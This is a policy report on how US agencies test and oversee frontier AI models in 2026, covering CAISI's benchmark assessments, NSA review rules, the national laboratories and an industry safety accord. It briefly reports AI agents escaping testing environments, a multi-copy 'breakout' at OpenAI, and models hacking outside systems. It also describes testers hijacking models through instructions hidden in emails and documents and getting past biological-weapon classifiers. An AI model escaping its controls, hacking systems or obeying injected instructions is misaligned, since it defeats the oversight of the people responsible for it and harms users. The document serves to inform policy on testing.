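The laboratories were using company models before Genesis began. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore would offer Claude to all of its roughly 10,000 staff, for work that includes nuclear deterrence. When the ban came in February 2026, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) also listed Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as a Claude user.

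When a laboratory runs a model on its own computer, scientists can test it with sensitive questions without sending them to the company that developed it. But they may still know little about how the company trained it.

The newer plans use AI to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In projects the White House announced in July 2026, the Pentagon and the NNSA will use agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The NNSA will also use AI to automate tests of new materials for the nuclear arsenal and to trace nuclear debris to its source. By December 3, Gil said the department was already deploying agents across the national laboratories and working toward a broader network (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*).

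These projects change the kind of testing the laboratories need. A scientist can check a chatbot's answer, but an agent that runs a long series of simulations may make a mistake partway through that nobody notices. A shorter certification process leaves less time to find it.

### Security costs

CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how the partnerships could weaken security. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but the computers they use to train AI, run scientific models and work with outside partners are often less protected. If a company's models are stored on these computers, a spy who breaks in to steal commercial AI might also obtain information about nuclear work.

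If American officials discovered such a break-in near nuclear systems, they might also mistake ordinary commercial theft for preparation to attack the arsenal, and retaliate more harshly than they otherwise would. CSIS thinks this prospect could deter some attackers, but it also makes any break-in that does happen more dangerous.

Attackers may not need to enter a laboratory. The Chinese hacking group Silk Typhoon has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone who uses the shared scientific data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also recommends that the government treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would entitle them to more help against hackers.

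The CSIS analysis predates the Genesis Mission and deals with outside attackers. The July 2026 breakout at OpenAI is a reason to worry about the agents as well. A laboratory gives an agent access on purpose, so defenses against intruders may not stop the agent from misusing that access.

According to CSIS, AI could also improve security by helping scientists find weaknesses in the nuclear stockpile before they become serious and helping defenders detect intrusions as they happen. Both are good reasons for the laboratories to use AI, but neither requires the companies to keep their unreleased models there.

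### Can the laboratories judge their suppliers?

The Energy Department now depends on the companies whose models it may have to judge. It has secured $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its Genesis partners. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Gil has said that the laboratories' own computing is not enough for the mission and that the department must work with other sectors to expand it. The department also helps the companies. Harriet Kung, then acting head of its Office of Science, told GovCIO that it was important to give them well-prepared data for training new models. A laboratory could therefore end up testing a model it had helped make.

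This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's dual role of promoting and regulating reactors, though the department doesn't license AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also favored speed, saying at the event where Kung spoke that AI companies should be "free to move fast".

How much this conflict of interest matters depends on the danger being tested for. If the NNSA found Claude too willing to explain bomb design, the department would lose little by saying so, because Anthropic could restrict the public version while weapons scientists kept using theirs. But if testers found that a company's agents deceived their users or escaped their controls, the department would have to consider shutting down agents in its own laboratories, and officials who had promised to double scientific productivity would have a strong reason to hope the finding was wrong.

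The department has some protection against pressure from any one company because it has agreements with several competing developers and says that what they produce for Genesis will not be tied to one hardware or software design. The NNSA also has its own administrator, while Gil runs Genesis from the science side of the department. But both answer to Wright, and the NNSA has its own Genesis projects. Having several suppliers also doesn't help much if the finding applies to all of their agents.

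Supporters of the partnerships can reply that people must work with AI directly to learn how to test it. Kung also said that the department needed to try to understand how private companies' models work. People who use a model every day learn when it gives confident but unfounded answers and which instructions produce its best results. Without that knowledge, a tester can easily conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. The Los Alamos researchers who complained in 2025 that the laboratories' AI effort was too small would presumably welcome the hands-on experience.

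This is a good argument for letting testers use the models, but scientists who use them for research won't necessarily become good testers. A Livermore chemist who wants Claude to solve a problem has no particular reason to check whether it would hide a mistake or help with a nerve agent. The laboratories would have to assign some scientists to testing and give them enough time and computing to do it. Those scientists should report to someone who is not responsible for the success of Genesis.

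The 2024 agreement offers a partial answer, since CAISI belongs to a different department. But in August 2026 CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission too. NIST is running two projects through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, so CAISI's testers need not be involved, but they now work for an agency with a stake in the program.

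## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing models before release

Under its 2024 agreement with the Energy Department, the Commerce Department leads most of the government's unclassified tests of AI models. CAISI does this work for the department, and by May 2026 it had agreements with five American developers that let it examine their models before release. It has published much more about Chinese models that anyone can download than about the American models it sees early.

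### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST. The institute wrote guidelines for developers and, in August 2024, signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. Innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", he said in the US Department of Commerce's announcement. A few days earlier he had told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST says CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American models with foreign ones, and look for backdoors and covert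 influence in the foreign ones.

The break was smaller than Lutnick suggested. CAISI kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, though it renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. CAISI took its latest name in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to obey that order.

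### What the agreements allow

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing of the companies' models before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI can also test the models after release, and the companies may give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

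Testers need those versions because a model may be able to answer questions that it refuses. A refusal can come from the model's training or from separate software that blocks certain requests. In mid-2026, CAISI measured the abilities of several Anthropic and OpenAI models with that software switched off. The models were still trained to refuse some requests, so the scores could be somewhat too low. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only a limited release because of its skill at cyberattacks.

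In those tests CAISI used the American models through cloud services but downloaded the Chinese ones and ran them on servers it controlled. It could therefore keep studying the Chinese models for as long as it liked, whereas the providers of the American models could change or withdraw them.

The company also decides how early to hand over a model. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

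CAISI gives its findings to the developer and can bring in other agencies to help with a test. The full model reports it has published since 2025 have been about Chinese systems, with American models included mainly for comparison.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

On September 17, 2026, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's report on the previous version, explains in detail how such a test works.

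Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI downloaded a compressed version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers, and checked its testing setup by reproducing two of the company's published results. It then tested the model on nine sets of problems in cyberattacks, software engineering, science and mathematics.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. SWE-Bench Verified uses real faults from public software projects, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science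 questions.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models. The table gives some of the scores in percent, with standard errors. The range from two standard errors below a score to two above it should contain the true score about 95 percent of the time.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
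| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

PortBench, the private test, was the most useful. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public and may have been included in training data. On PortBench it was 36 points behind, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, since every score on them was above 90 percent.

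CAISI then combined the results using item response theory, a method from human exams. It gives each model an ability score and each problem a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a problem. If one model solves half the problems at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points better should solve ten out of eleven. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cyberattacks alone, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

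A single score can summarize how far China is behind, but it can also hide that a model is mediocre at most things and dangerous at one. CAISI partly deals with this by calculating a separate score for cyberattacks, but it doesn't do so for biology. Its biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, which shows weak safeguards but not how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

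### How far to trust the scores

The British institute, UK AISI, reached a similar conclusion in its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and the slightly older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind the leading models. The agreement is reassuring, but the two institutes are not completely independent, because CAISI runs many of its tests on software UK AISI developed.

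The standard errors leave out some of the uncertainty. On the mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI adopted a prompt that Z.ai recommends. When the two governments tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that July, they reported a score of 24 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, up from 21.4 percent a few days earlier. Their report doesn't explain the difference, which is large compared with a standard error of 0.9. A change in the setup is the most likely cause.

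CAISI stopped most of its GLM-5.2 tests after the equivalent of a million tokens (pieces of words) or less, and it stopped ExploitBench after 300 messages. An attacker with more money could let the model keep trying, so the scores are closer to a lower limit on what it can do.

CAISI gave up some thoroughness for speed when it tested Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) and the British institute published their results on July 23, a week after the model came out and before its weights were due to be public, whereas the GLM-5.2 report had taken a month. But they could run only a few cyber tests, and the model's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than the other scores.

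They also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm. Still, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had let it in. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the same model escaped from a testing environment in August (Khanna, 2026).

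### Weaknesses in company safeguards

CAISI has also found faults in American companies' products, mainly because the companies invited it to look for them. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the agent could have taken control of a customer's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

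Anthropic described similar work the same month. It had given the American and British testers early versions of the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, along with internal documents about how the classifiers worked. The testers found several ways to get past the classifiers. Anthropic patched most of these individually, but one was serious enough that the company redesigned part of the system.

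These cases show what outside testers can add, since both companies had strong security teams that had missed the problems. But the companies chose what to disclose and when, so the cases can't show how often CAISI finds something serious, or what happens when a company disagrees with it.

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 and the American models by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that they had to read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but the American models resisted longer when an automated system kept searching for new ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused to build an attack when the request was presented as an ordinary technical task. CAISI notes that these results matter less for open-weight models, because people who run one themselves can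 remove its refusals altogether.

### The interagency task force

CAISI has few specialists in weapons or intelligence, so it borrows them from other agencies. In November 2024, its predecessor set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The other members were the departments and agencies that already dealt with each danger: the Department of Energy and its national laboratories for nuclear weapons, the National Institutes of Health for biology, the Department of Homeland Security for infrastructure, and the Defense Department and the National Security Agency for military and cyber risks.

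Members were meant to lend experts and equipment, develop tests together and jointly assess new models. A biologist at NIH, for example, can tell whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, which CAISI's published biology test does not measure.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST still listed coordinating other agencies as part of CAISI's national security work, along with assessing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. NIST's current description of the center names most of the same departments but not the task force. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works, because the tests that depend most on other agencies are the least likely to become public.

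### A weak position in Washington

CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model. If it finds a danger, it can warn the company and other officials, but it cannot stop the release. It has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, which could give companies some commercial reason to act on its findings. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the American system for vetting models has little influence over real outcomes.

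No law guarantees that CAISI will continue to exist. The Commerce Department created it and can reorganize it, as Lutnick did in 2025. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. ABC News reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was filling in.

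The White House has also taken more control of the staff. In October it was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to its science and cyber offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now change or hide findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

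The evidence of interference with what CAISI publishes is better. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI no longer published findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered censorship in 2025, but the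 GLM-5.2 report does not.

The Associated Press exaggerated, however, when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. CAISI released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September, and NIST has since asked for comments on the center's draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The center still has not published a full report on any new American model.

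### The argument for voluntary access

There is a serious argument for voluntary testing, which Lutnick prefers. A company legally required to submit a model will submit only what its lawyers say the law covers, and only once the model is in the state the law describes. If the tester can't punish it, the company can share an unfinished model, switch off the safeguards and admit that it isn't sure about a weakness. It may also explain how the safeguards work, which saves the testers weeks of guessing.

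CAISI's record fits this account. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing when no federal law required it, gave the testers versions of their models that the public couldn't use, and fixed the problems the testers found. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Similarly, in 2021 a research official volunteered information about planned coronavirus experiments that the select agent rules did not yet cover.

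All of this shows that willing companies can be frank, but not that a law would have made them less frank. It is also little evidence about how unwilling companies would behave. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements 21 months after OpenAI and Anthropic did. If a company held back its most worrying model, CAISI's records would not show it.

Aviation suggests that governments can require safety tests and still get voluntary disclosure. American aircraft makers must prove to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design is safe before airlines can use it. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and the FAA often won't penalize those who do. NASA collects the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. A similar approach to AI would require a basic test of every frontier model and let companies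 show CAISI more than the law requires, with some protection for what they reveal. That protection would have to be reliable, and companies may doubt any promise from an office whose director can lose his job in four days.

### How early CAISI sees a model

CAISI sets test methods through its guidelines for developers, which is the first degree of involvement, and works with companies to test models before release, which is the second. It does not have the standing presence inside the companies that the third degree would require.

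The agreements cover models before and after public release, but their announced terms don't give CAISI access from the day a company's employees start using a model. Even if employees are already using a model, CAISI's tests show what it can do, but not which systems the company has connected it to or what employees have allowed it to change. A tester questioning one model through a cloud service would probably not have foreseen the July breakout at OpenAI, in which several copies worked together.

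## The National Security Agency and the White House arrangements of 2026

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, but in June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in judging how dangerous a new model's hacking abilities are. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Tens of thousands of people work at the Maryland compound that houses its headquarters, and much of their work is secret.

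### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. For example, it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

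Section 3 of the order, on new AI models, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the civilian cyber agency CISA and other defense officials. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, had a consulting role in designing the arrangements, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult about a particular model.

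The agencies also had to design a voluntary process for developers, which works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

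The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which normally comes before the public release, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 took about a month, so the NSA may have less time than a thorough test needs.

Nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order to challenge the decision in court.

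The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its users, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Developers might decline to take part, the secret definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order provides no new money. Collecting in government systems sensitive details about models could also attract spies.

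On June 5, Trump signed a related memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also gives the NSA's AI Security Center a role in helping companies protect their data centers. The NSA therefore judges models that its own analysts will want to use, much as the Energy Department may have to judge its Genesis suppliers.

### An unpublished framework

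CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House met its deadline. But officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3.

The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the fullest account of the meeting. The participants were still discussing whether they needed to meet again to settle the details. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were jointly leading the work, and nobody had overall responsibility for it.

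Officials told the companies that they would not ask to test open-weight models for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption. It is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. One argument for the exemption is that the British and American tests found GLM-5.2, an open model, to be several months behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks, so reviewing closed models gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

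In September, a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it for selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The White House still had not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

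### Whether a release needs approval

Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They gave no evidence for this, but two events in June 2026 support it.

In the middle of that month, a directive from the Commerce Department's export control office forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. This was evidently the 18-day shutdown that Rasser described. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner's access individually. Yicai reported both cases, and the Congressional Research Service also mentions the action against Anthropic.

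Both happened before the framework was finished. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing did not prevent the action against Anthropic, because the clause limits only what Section 3 authorizes and the government used its separate export control powers.

There may have been more cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" in an arrangement resembling a secret system of regulation. He did not name the models or his sources, so we cannot tell whether these models include the ones from the June cases.

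Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. For the largest developers of closed models, this is close to an approval requirement. The order still lets them release a model without asking, but they know that officials may take it down afterward. Developers of open-weight models don't face the same review, so Hashim and colleagues' description doesn't fit the whole industry.

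An informal veto also gives companies less protection than a licensing law normally would. A licensing agency usually has to publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it was evaluating models and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

### Secret criteria

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the public can't know where the NSA sets its threshold or whether it applies that threshold consistently. Developers without security clearances might not know either. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where outsiders can read at least some of the criteria and courts can eventually review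 the records. She also objects to an intelligence agency helping to decide which outside organizations get the most capable models first.

Hickok acknowledges the main argument for secrecy, which is that a published test would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the questions and the threshold could also train its model to score just below that threshold.

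These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but they don't justify the White House hiding how long a review takes, how officials choose trusted partners, or how many models they have held back. CAISI already publishes PortBench scores without revealing the test problems. The NSA could not be as open about attacks on real systems, but it could publish its procedures without revealing the questions.

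Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the final decision on each model, and that no qualified outsider checks either. It proposes that the Defense Department use existing FFRDCs, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

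This would give government laboratories a clear role in the process. The centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, so the government would avoid the 18 months it usually takes to set up a new one. They also don't depend on money from AI companies. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch an honest error in the NSA's test, but would find it harder to tell the agency that it was using the test unfairly.

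### The September accord

The White House's other arrangement relies on the companies to check themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

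The accord goes further than the executive order by covering biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and by applying during training, long before a model reaches a trusted partner. It also calls for companies to make sure their models don't accidentally break into other systems, as several had that summer.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, was not among the six signatories.

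Basu also notes a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company saw a danger early and could not get their managers to act. An internal team like the one the accord describes might have had the same problem. The accord addresses this by having the internal team and the auditors report to the board committee.

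The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the government's side of the arrangements. Clayton's responsibilities include the NSA. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a Defense Department undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss new laws or rules.

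The accord contained no dates until December 3, when the companies and the task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
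| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards to be audited are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

None of the four layers involves a government laboratory. CAISI, the national laboratories and the NSA can keep testing models under their own arrangements, but the accord doesn't require companies to show them anything. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, who will have a reason to keep the client happy. Accountants have the same problem, and since 2002 American law has required a public oversight board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A government laboratory could do something similar for AI by repeating a sample of each auditor's tests.

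### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

While the task force was setting these deadlines, the public learned that AI companies had already told the government of an alarming discovery about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and private messages secret.

Much of the internet's cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. In the RSA system, for example, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes, and no known method can recover them from a large enough number in a reasonable time. A better method would weaken every system that uses RSA, even those programmed without mistakes. Quantum computers may one day be able to recover the primes fast enough, so NIST has issued "post-quantum"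 standards based on different mathematical problems.

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum standards. It told them to remove several methods the government has not approved, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use, but did not say anyone had broken those methods.

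The agencies did not say which systems the discoveries affected, and people struggled to judge how serious the danger was. An NSA notice called it "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The official statements may be consistent, because spies can collect encrypted messages today and read them when a method becomes available. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet is therefore still a threat to information that must stay secret for decades.

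On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

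A few days before the government's warning, Anthropic published research on possible attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematical basis of some post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic says the research has no practical consequences for current systems but lowers its long-term confidence in one family of lattice methods. The joint statement describes the secret weaknesses as unrelated to these papers. Independent cryptographers can check the published research and debate how far to trust the replacement for today's cryptography, but they have to take the reason for hurrying largely on faith because the companies are withholding the other findings.

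### The request to pause

*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research some weeks before the public warning. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to a summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. By December 8 the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

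If the NSA did ask, it had a serious reason. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Organizations can replace weak cryptography before a working attack exists. More research would bring such an attack closer and make the work more valuable to thieves.

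Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote in *Fortune* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in their joint statement and added that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them.

The historical record partly supports each side. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They made the standard resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics published the same method around 1990. The secret had lasted more than 15 years because very few people were able to make the discovery. In 2026, by contrast, two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other,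 which is good evidence for Goldwasser's view that others will follow.

A pause would also have to last for years to protect everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until 2027 to replace their own cryptography, and federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. A few months' delay at two American companies would not be long enough, whereas further research would show which systems need replacing first. The companies' compromise of continuing to test while restricting who can see the results looks better than a complete halt, provided that their security can prevent the results from being stolen.

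### A warning that came from the companies

The government got an early warning because company researchers looked for a danger and reported what they found. No public evidence suggests that the NSA or CAISI discovered these weaknesses by testing the companies' models. VandeHei reports that private discussions with both agencies had been going on since the summer.

The review under Executive Order 14409 might well have missed these cryptographic weaknesses. A benchmark usually gives a model problems whose answers the tester already knows or can check. To find a new weakness in cryptography, researchers have to let a model explore an open question for as long as it takes and then recognize that it has found something. The companies had the models and the computing power to do this during development, whereas the government's 30-day review period comes near the end of development.

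The discovery was also easy to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, so they gained little by hiding a flaw in it. Disclosing it did not require them to withdraw a product or admit that one of their models had misbehaved. A company that found its best model deceiving the people who supervise it would have much more to lose by telling the government.

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test top models for such dangers and cope with an encryption crisis. That is fair for codebreaking but overstated for testing in general, since CAISI has found flaws in American companies' safeguards and the NNSA knows more about nuclear weapons.

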